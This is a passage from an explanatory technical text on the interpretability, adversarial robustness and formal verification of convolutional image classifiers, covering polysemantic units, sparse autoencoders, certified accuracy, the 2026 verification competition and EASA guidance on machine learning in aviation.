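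| | ResNet-34 | 45.3 → 44.5 | 89.7 → 91.5 | 86.1 → 83.8 |
| About 200 passes instead of 40 | VGG-13 | 42.2 → 42.2 | 83.1 → 83.2 | 82.8 → 81.2 |
| | ResNet-34 | 45.7 → 43.8 | 91.5 → 92.2 | 85.3 → 83.3 |

The sparsity loss, which penalises the size of the activations in the measured layer, had by far the largest effect. Dropout made VGG-13's units clearer but also more alike, probably because a network that loses random units during training learns redundant ones. One unit in the network trained without dropout responded to both feathers and sunsets, while its closest match in the network trained with dropout responded only to flamingo feathers. Dropout had little effect on ResNet-34, and augmentation had no consistent effect.

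These measurements partly support the finding about batch normalisation. VGG-13 had a clarity of 41.8% without it and 35.5% with it, and the gap remained when the researchers added dropout or the sparsity loss. But without augmentation, the two versions had about the same clarity (34.3% and 35.6%). Networks with batch normalisation can also still have readable units. ResNet-152, which uses it throughout, had detectors for more distinct concepts than any other architecture Bau and colleagues tested, though it also has many more units in its last convolutional layer.

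A designer can also train a network to be readable from the start. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models in which training keeps most weights at zero, so each unit has only a few connections. The long-term goal is to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size. Such a model would avoid the need to decipher a dense network, but it would not explain the networks already in use.

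### Whether better networks are easier to read

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could interpret units in nine vision models. Participants saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Neither larger models nor more training data made the choice easier, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

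*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the participants with an automatic score that agrees well with the human results. The score let them cover more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units.

Among networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, however, Dreyer and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 with more extensive training had clearer units than an ordinary one, and that small, less accurate CNNs tended to be harder to read. The choice of layer may explain part of the conflict. They measured the layer just before the class scores, where a well-trained network may have units that each respond to a single category. Such units look clear even if those in earlier layers do not. In their own smaller experiments, however, ResNet-34's units became slightly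 less clear with longer training. There is no good reason to expect that improving accuracy will also make networks readable.

Reading a unit correctly does not make it easy to change the network's behaviour. Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and found units that responded to rulers, plasters and reddened skin. These units affected the diagnosis, although a ruler beside a mole is not evidence of the disease. The researchers removed 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the class scores, but adding a red tint to images of other skin conditions still lowered accuracy on them by more than 20%. Only retraining the network on images with such artefacts pasted on at random made it much less sensitive to them. The remaining units evidently still carried information about redness, even though none had looked like a redness detector.

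### Units with several meanings

Information can remain after a unit is removed because features and units do not have to correspond one to one. One unit of InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation to check that it does not detect a subtle property shared by all three. Units like this, which respond to several unrelated features, are called polysemantic, and they make circuits much harder to trace. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

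Olah and colleagues found a circuit that suggests how such units arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The weights to the next layer spread this car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than forming another pure car detector. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it lets a layer represent more features than it has units.

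A layer with two units can hold three features in this way if their directions are 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's direction, adding the products and applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely appear in the same image, such as cars and dogs. The first unit takes part in all three features, so someone who studies it alone will find it polysemantic.

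A space with many dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. This may be why narrow networks are sometimes harder to read. Dreyer and colleagues found higher polysemanticity in ResNet-18 than in wider networks and suggest that it has too few units for its features. Packing features this way also explains how a layer can contain a feature that no one finds by inspecting units, because the feature is only a small part of what each unit does.

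### Separating mixed features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo superposition. It approximates the activations x at one image position as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i,

where each d_i is a learned direction, f_i(x) is the strength of that feature at this position, and b is a constant. There are more directions than units, but only a few strengths should differ from zero at once. In its basic form, the training loss is

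‖x − b − Σ f_i(x) d_i‖² + λ Σ f_i(x).

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features or strong ones, and the hyperparameter λ sets the balance.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the method to the five layers of early vision, with two to eight times as many features as units. The autoencoder split a second-layer unit that researchers had been unable to classify into features for brightness gradients in different directions, colour contrasts and complicated edge patterns. In mixed3b, it found curve detectors for orientations that none of the ten known curve-detecting units covers. The network represents these curves as combinations of units.

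Another unit in mixed3b responds to curves of two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. As λ rose, the third feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples, not a systematic count, so the share of InceptionV1's polysemantic units that the method can resolve is unknown.

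The experiment also shows that the features found depend on the tool's settings. For the same network, a low λ gives an account with a double-curve feature that almost disappears at a high λ. The high-λ account is easier to understand, but this does not prove that the network uses two separate features.

Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles, had a similar doubt about features they found in networks trained on handwritten digits. The features looked meaningful and affected the correct class scores, but they might only have been clusters of similar images. The researchers had hoped that the reconstruction error would stop falling sharply at some number of features, which would have suggested a true number of features, but they saw no such point. To get a low error, they needed either about as many features as images or many active features per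 image.

A 2026 study of language models found that single features also varied with the seed, but the subspaces they span recurred. Different runs can produce different pairs of directions that span the same plane, just as u and v span the same plane as the lamp and bed detectors. If this also holds for CNNs, claims about a group of features should be more reliable than claims about any one of them. Earlier results from Wang and colleagues suggest it may not, since they found few shared subspaces in the middle layers of separately trained CNNs, though by a strict standard.

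### The case for single units, and more than one description

Two publications argue that researchers gave up on single units too early. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. In "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" (November 2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic report that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can therefore have several meanings across a dataset but a clear one in each context.

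Both results concern language models, but they fit some of the evidence from CNNs. Rotating AlexNet's axes destroyed many detectors, which would not have happened if its units had been arbitrary mixtures, and raters could describe 64% of the units in one AlexNet. After the ReLU, most CNN units also have no negative activations that could carry a separate meaning. But describing each unit by one main role is incomplete, because weak secondary responses in thousands of units can add up, as the melanoma network's reaction to redness suggests.

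Even if every unit had a clear label, there could be several correct accounts of how the network reaches a decision. Suppose that two units, s₁ and s₂, both have an activation of 1 when a dog's snout is visible and 0 otherwise, and that the network answers "dog" if

0.5 s₁ + 0.5 s₂ > 0.4.

With a snout, the sum is 1. If a researcher deletes either unit, the sum falls to 0.5 and the answer stays the same. A circuit with only s₁ reproduces every decision, and so does one with only s₂. Wide CNNs contain many redundant units, so this is probably common.

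In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also matched the same network's internal activations, so passing the usual tests did not single out one explanation.

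Some explanations are still better than others. The weights determine the whole computation, and an explanation is wrong if it mispredicts the result of editing them. In the snout example, deleting both units lowers the sum to 0, so the claim that s₂ plays no part leads to a wrong prediction once s₁ is gone. More edits can rule out more explanations, though some may remain. Two correct explanations can also serve different purposes, as a street map and a railway map of the same city do.

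The explanation of how curve detectors work has passed an unusual number of tests, including feature visualisation, responses to drawn curves, a reading of the weights and a copy with hand-set weights. A wrong explanation would have had to predict all these results by chance. Researchers had sorted many other units into families by 2020 after looking at example images and weights for only a few minutes each.

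## Which properties of the learned function can be guaranteed

InceptionV1's curve detectors are among the best-understood units in any CNN, yet a barely visible change to a drawing can shift their activation by several standard deviations. Knowing what a unit usually detects does not guarantee how the network will treat every image. Some users need such a guarantee, for example that sensor noise will never turn a "malignant" label into "benign". Designers influence this behavior indirectly, by choosing layers, a learning rate, a weight decay and training data. No known formula gives the hyperparameters that will produce a required property of f_θ, so for most properties the designer has to train a network, check it, change a setting and try again.

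Designers can build a property into a network's architecture, so that it holds for any weights. They can also encourage the property during training, which guarantees nothing, or try to prove it for the trained network. A proof applies only to that network, and the result may not hold after retraining, because the share of inputs for which the property can be proven can vary widely between random seeds.

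### A flaw that test accuracy does not reveal

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network gives it the wrong label. A network can be highly accurate on ordinary test images and still misclassify nearly all of them after such changes.

The linear regions of a ReLU network help explain why. Within one region, the gap between the correct category's score and a rival's is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. An image for VGG-16 has 150,528 input values. Suppose that each has a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 in this sum, and that values run from 0 to 1. If we move every value up or down at random by one brightness level, or 1/255, most of the effects cancel and the gap typically changes by about 0.0015. If we choose each direction so that the gap shrinks, it falls by

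150,528 · 0.001 / 255 = 0.59,

which is 388 times as much. The gradient gives these directions directly. In a real network the weights of the sum change whenever a unit switches, so attackers usually take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Ordinary camera noise almost never has this pattern, so a test set of ordinary photographs does not reveal the problem.

Small changes in many different directions can alter the label a network gives a typical image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied 100 CIFAR-10 images that their ResNets classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that alters the label, then for the smallest one at a right angle to the first, and so on. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes became visible only after the fiftieth direction. The search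 can miss smaller changes, so the true borders between categories may be even closer to the images.

Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the distance and curvature of these borders far more than architecture or test accuracy did. A more accurate network is therefore not necessarily harder to fool.

### Guarantees that hold for any weights

A designer can make any classifier f ignore mirror reflection by averaging its scores for an image and its mirror image:

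F(x) = ½ · ( f(x) + f(mirror x) ).

Reflecting x only swaps the two terms, so F gives x and its reflection the same scores whatever the weights are. Computing F takes two runs of the network per image, and the same method for quarter turns takes four. The guarantee can also be unwanted, since F would give "b" and "d" the same scores in a plain typeface, where the letters are mirror images.

Stability under shifts is harder to guarantee because of stride, and even the alias-free convnet is exactly stable only under wrap-around shifts. It was also slightly less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet-50. Exact symmetries like these cover few of the changes users care about. No one can describe the effects of rain or a new camera, for example, as a simple rearrangement of pixels.

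Bounded sensitivity covers small changes of every kind. Suppose a layer can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a factor L₁, the next by at most L₂, and so on. The whole network then increases distances by at most

L = L₁ · L₂ · … · L_n.

L is the most a network can multiply the distance between two inputs, where distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all values. If the highest score leads the next by m, no input change shorter than m/(√2 · L) can alter the label. The √2 allows for both scores moving towards each other at once. With a lead of 0.4 and L = 1, no change shorter than 0.28 can alter the label. If ten layers each have a factor of 2, L is 1,024 and the guaranteed distance falls to about 0.0003. Designers therefore build or rescale the layers so that each factor is at most 1.

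Bounding a network's sensitivity to changes in its input limits the functions it can represent, which lowers accuracy. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports CNNs with bounded sensitivity that classified 45.6% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. For 35.0% of the images, the label was correct and provably stable under every change to the pixel values with a Euclidean length of up to 0.14. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of that length alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

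The bound on sensitivity holds for any weights, but training has to produce large leads on the right categories. A designer therefore still cannot say beforehand how many images the guarantee will cover.

### Properties that training can only encourage

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss within a limit ε:

minimise over θ the average of max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ), where the maximum runs over all changes δ no larger than ε.

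Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation, so the training procedure approximates it with a few gradient steps on the image. Klabunde and colleagues note that a larger ε usually makes the network more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, by about 13 points for their ResNet-50. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the borders between categories and moves them away from the images. In their adversarially trained network, perturbations that changed the label became noticeable at about the twentieth direction.

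Larger networks and more training data have reduced the accuracy lost by making a network robust. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CNN that classified 93.7% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, and 73.7% after a standard set of attacks had changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. The 73.7% is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, because a better attack could succeed on more images. Better attacks have often defeated defences that had seemed robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine newly published defences and completely defeated six. Many of the nine had only made the gradient useless to the attacker, without moving the borders between classes.

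Another approach penalises a network for relying on parts of an image that people consider irrelevant. The designer marks those pixels and adds

λ · Σ (∂S/∂x_i)²

to the loss, where the sum runs over the marked pixels and S is a class score or its logarithm. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations Are Useful*, tested such penalties on handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The patch indicated the digit during training but was misleading in the test. Accuracy was 60.1% without a penalty and 99.0% with a penalty on the gradient. In a second task, the misleading clue was the colour of the digit itself. The gradient penalty then left accuracy at 0.2%, the same as without it. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels there, so marking pixels as irrelevant cannot separate them.

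Black and colleagues proved that a classifier's labels reveal little about its gradients. Even when the right pixels are marked, then, a small gradient does not guarantee that the label is independent of them. A network could have a small penalty on its training images and still depend on the corner patch.

### Networks with named or grouped units

The first part of a concept bottleneck network predicts properties that people have named, such as wing colour or beak shape. The second part computes the label from these predictions alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used 112 such properties to distinguish 200 species of birds. An ordinary network was 82.5% accurate. The bottleneck network reached 76.0% when they trained its two parts separately and 80.1% when they trained them together. A user who notices that the network got the wing colour wrong can correct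 the colour and obtain a new label.

This architecture guarantees that the label depends on the image only through the listed values, but not that the value named "wing colour" measures wing colour. When both parts train together, the part that computes the values can encode other useful information in slight variations of them, and the part that predicts the label can learn to decode it. Labelling 112 properties for every training image is also a lot of work.

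Grouping units requires no such labels. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) divides the units of each layer into groups before training and adds a loss that is low when the units in a group respond to the same image areas. For two units with sharply defined areas, the loss equals one minus the overlap score from *Network Dissection*. If each unit covers 10 positions and they share 6, the loss is 1 − 6/14 = 0.57. A second term discourages each unit from responding in several distant places, and a third pushes the weights of unneeded groups towards zero.

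Varshneya and colleagues tested the method on generated images of squares, circles and triangles in three colours. Counting each colour, each shape and each combination gives 15 concepts. The network was trained only to detect whether a square was present. With ordinary weight decay, its second layer had detectors for 10 of the concepts, and with the method's three added terms it had detectors for 14. When the labels specified all the shapes and colours, the network learned the concepts well even without the added terms. On real photographs, they report better interpretability scores in most but not all cases.

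A detector for squares makes the network easier to inspect, but it does not limit how the next layer uses the detector's output. A user who needs a property to hold for every image in a set still has to prove it.

### How a proof about a network works

A verifier is a program that either proves a trained network has a stated property or finds an input that violates it. To check stability under small changes to an image, the verifier lets every pixel vary within an interval and calculates how the network's scores can change.

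The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces every number with a range. If a lies between 1 and 2 and b between 3 and 5, then a + b lies between 4 and 7, and b − a between 1 and 4. The verifier passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the correct category's score range lies entirely above every other category's, no allowed change to the input alters the label. This takes little more computation than two ordinary runs of the network, but the ranges are often far too wide to prove that the label stays the same.

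If two units both compute ReLU(x), where x lies between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. Interval arithmetic returns a range from −1 to 1, because it tracks only the range of each unit and not the fact that both depend on the same x. In a deep network, each layer makes the bounds looser.

A better method keeps formulas in x instead of ranges. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is simply x, so the verifier calculates x − x = 0 and the range is exact. The method loses precision when x can be on either side of zero. For x between −1 and 1, the verifier can enclose the bent curve of the ReLU between two straight lines:

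αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2,

for any α between 0 and 1. To get an upper limit on the difference, it takes the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second:

(x + 1)/2 − αx.

With α = 0 or α = 1, this can be as high as 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = 0.5, it is always 0.5, so the range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. Good verifiers use gradient steps to search for such values of α.

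Case splitting removes the rest of the error. Both units equal x when x is at least 0, and both equal 0 when x is below 0, so their difference is 0 in each case. The two cases cover every x, which proves that the difference is always 0.

Each unit whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases to check. Ten such units give up to 1,024 cases, and thirty can give more than a billion. Verifiers avoid checking most of these cases by splitting one unit at a time and dropping any branch where linear bounds already settle whether the property holds. Allowing larger changes to the network's input makes verification harder because more units can then take either sign. Among networks of the same size, those with fewer such units are easier to verify.

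Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Part of their proof translates logic puzzles into networks. For inputs of 0 (false) and 1 (true), for example, the statement "a or b" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b),

which is 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore also quickly solve every such puzzle, along with thousands of other problems for which no one knows a fast general method. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so particular networks can still be easy to verify.

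Reluplex was the first solver of its kind designed for deep networks, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). Researchers used it to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Those networks have only five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so people could state the requirements in terms of the inputs. For an image classifier, nobody can specify which grids of pixels show a dog, so most image properties that verifiers handle are about small changes to given photographs.

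### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists thirteen tools. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which optimises linear bounds, splits the problem into cases and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second. PyRAT, from the French research centre CEA-List, came third.

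The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | about 2 minutes |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | about 100 seconds |
| ResNet for small ImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | about 100 seconds |
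| VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

Verifiers can be applied to CNNs of realistic size, but each problem usually covers only inputs close to one image. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got nothing if they ran out of time. The large penalty makes sense because a false proof is worse than no proof.

Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every operation, so the computed label can differ from the exact one close to a border between two categories. Ladner and colleagues therefore checked counterexamples in one fixed software environment and counted one as fully valid only if it violated the property there without any tolerance. They concede that this makes the borderline cases reproducible but does not settle them. A hospital that runs a verified network on different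 hardware could in principle get a label that the proof excludes.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no allowed change to the image alters the label. Ordinary networks usually have very low certified accuracy because the bounds a verifier can calculate on their outputs are too loose. Researchers therefore include these bounds in the training loss. For example, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues trained a seven-layer CNN on a mixture of adversarial loss and a loss calculated from interval bounds (*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, 2023).

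Randomised smoothing works with classifiers that are too large for a verifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the leading label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, no change shorter than

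σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25, a safe distance of 0.5 requires p to be at least 97.7%.

The proof holds for any classifier. But p has to be estimated from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in their experiments. They needed 100,000 noisy copies to certify one image. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues removed the noise with an image generator and then classified the result with a large vision transformer.

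| Method | Data | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval limits in training (De Palma and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | each value by 2/255 | about 80% | about 63% |
| Interval limits in training (De Palma and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | each value by 8/255 | about 53% | about 35% |
| Bounded sensitivity (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet | length 0.14 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
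| Smoothing (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter) | ImageNet | length 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing with noise removal (Carlini and colleagues) | ImageNet | length 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% |

Rows that allow different kinds of change are not comparable. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of 35% is less than half of the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached against known attacks. Their network was much larger and was trained on far more images, so the difficulty of proving robustness explains only part of the gap.

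All these guarantees apply only to images close to a particular image. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, alters each pixel value by a third of a brightness level. Turning the camera slightly changes the pixels far more than that. A certificate also does not show whether the network's label was correct or which features the network used.

### Reducing the differences between runs

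Summers and Dinneen found that averaging several networks makes the result depend less on the seed, but averaging twenty networks takes twenty times as much computation. Averaging is also a weak defence against adversarial examples, since an image made to fool one network often fools others trained with different seeds.

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, derived limits on how much separately trained models can disagree. They consider models that predict numbers and define the disagreement D as the average squared difference between two models' predictions. Their starting point is an exact identity:

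D = 2 · (E₁ + E₂ − 2E_avg),

where E₁ and E₂ are the models' average squared errors and E_avg is the error of their averaged prediction. Suppose the correct value is 1 and the models predict 0.6 and 1. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0, and the averaged prediction of 0.8 has an error of 0.04. The formula gives 2 · (0.16 − 0.08) = 0.16, which is indeed the square of 0.4.

Two models can therefore disagree only as far as averaging them would reduce the error. Eaton and colleagues call the method anchoring because it compares both models with their average, which nobody has to build. They apply it to stacking, which trains k models separately and then fits the best weighted sum of their outputs. If R_k is the expected error with k models, the expected disagreement between two such combinations is at most

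4 · (R_k − R_2k).

If a stack of 10 models has an error of 0.080 and a stack of 20 has an error of 0.078, two independent stacks of 10 have an expected disagreement of at most 0.008. A user can measure the drop in error on held-out data and keep doubling the number of models until the drop is small.

The argument also applies to single neural networks. Two networks with n units each, placed side by side, form a network with 2n units that outputs their average. If the best network with 2n units is only slightly better than the best one with n, any two nearly optimal networks with n units must make similar predictions, even if their weights are completely different.

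This theorem is of limited use for CNNs because it assumes that training finds nearly the best network with n units, of any architecture, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. In the worst case, a user might also need up to 2¹⁰⁰ models to be certain of finding a point where doubling k lowers the error by at most 0.01, although real error curves usually flatten much sooner.

The limit also applies to an average, so a disagreement of 0.008 would allow two models to give opposite answers, 0 and 1, in 0.8% of cases. Eaton and colleagues point out that agreement does not imply accuracy either, since two models can agree because both have failed to learn the pattern.

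A designer can also train several equally accurate networks and choose among them with a further test. Because of underspecification, such networks can differ widely on other kinds of images. D'Amour and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.4 points in accuracy on pixelated images. If accuracies were normally distributed, the best of 50 networks would be about 5 points above the average. Part of that lead may be luck, so the designer needs separate pixelated images to confirm the choice.

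Using a further test to choose between networks trained with different seeds may improve only what that test measures, since Jordan found no seed that was generally robust. A network selected for its performance on pixelated images may perform no better on foggy ones. The further test can also be the share of images on which a network is provably stable, and the large differences between seeds suggest that measuring this would often be worth the effort.

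### What European aviation guidance asks for

Aviation authorities have begun to ask about the training process as well as the trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. Under Objective LM-11, applicants should provide "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms." The accompanying explanation mentions replaced training examples, added noise and labelling errors as sources of instability, and says applicants may also consider random initialisation, optimisation methods and hyperparameter tuning. Under Objective LM-07-SL, applicants should also provide evidence that the training process is reproducible.

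The guidance thus calls for evidence of stability but sets no limit on how much two training runs may differ. Applicants define the acceptable levels themselves and must document them. For example, an airline supplier could train twenty networks with different seeds, report how much each pair disagrees, and argue that the disagreement is low enough for the intended use.

EASA also asks applicants to verify that the finished network is stable over the full range of operating conditions (objective LM-12) and to test it in adverse conditions, including adversarial ones (LM-13). It considers formal proofs promising for LM-13 but describes them as "limited to local evaluations". It also asks for quantifiable bounds on the error on new data, but acknowledges that the bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

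EASA is revising these objectives. Its proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation (EASA, 2026). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) lists the proposed objective SU-LM-05 as the counterpart of LM-11 and also as a counterpart of LM-07-SL, so stability and reproducibility now appear to fall partly under one objective.

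Both issues are guidance, not binding rules. In November 2025 the agency separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add this framework to the regulations for individual areas of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as a proposal that would support future rulemaking.
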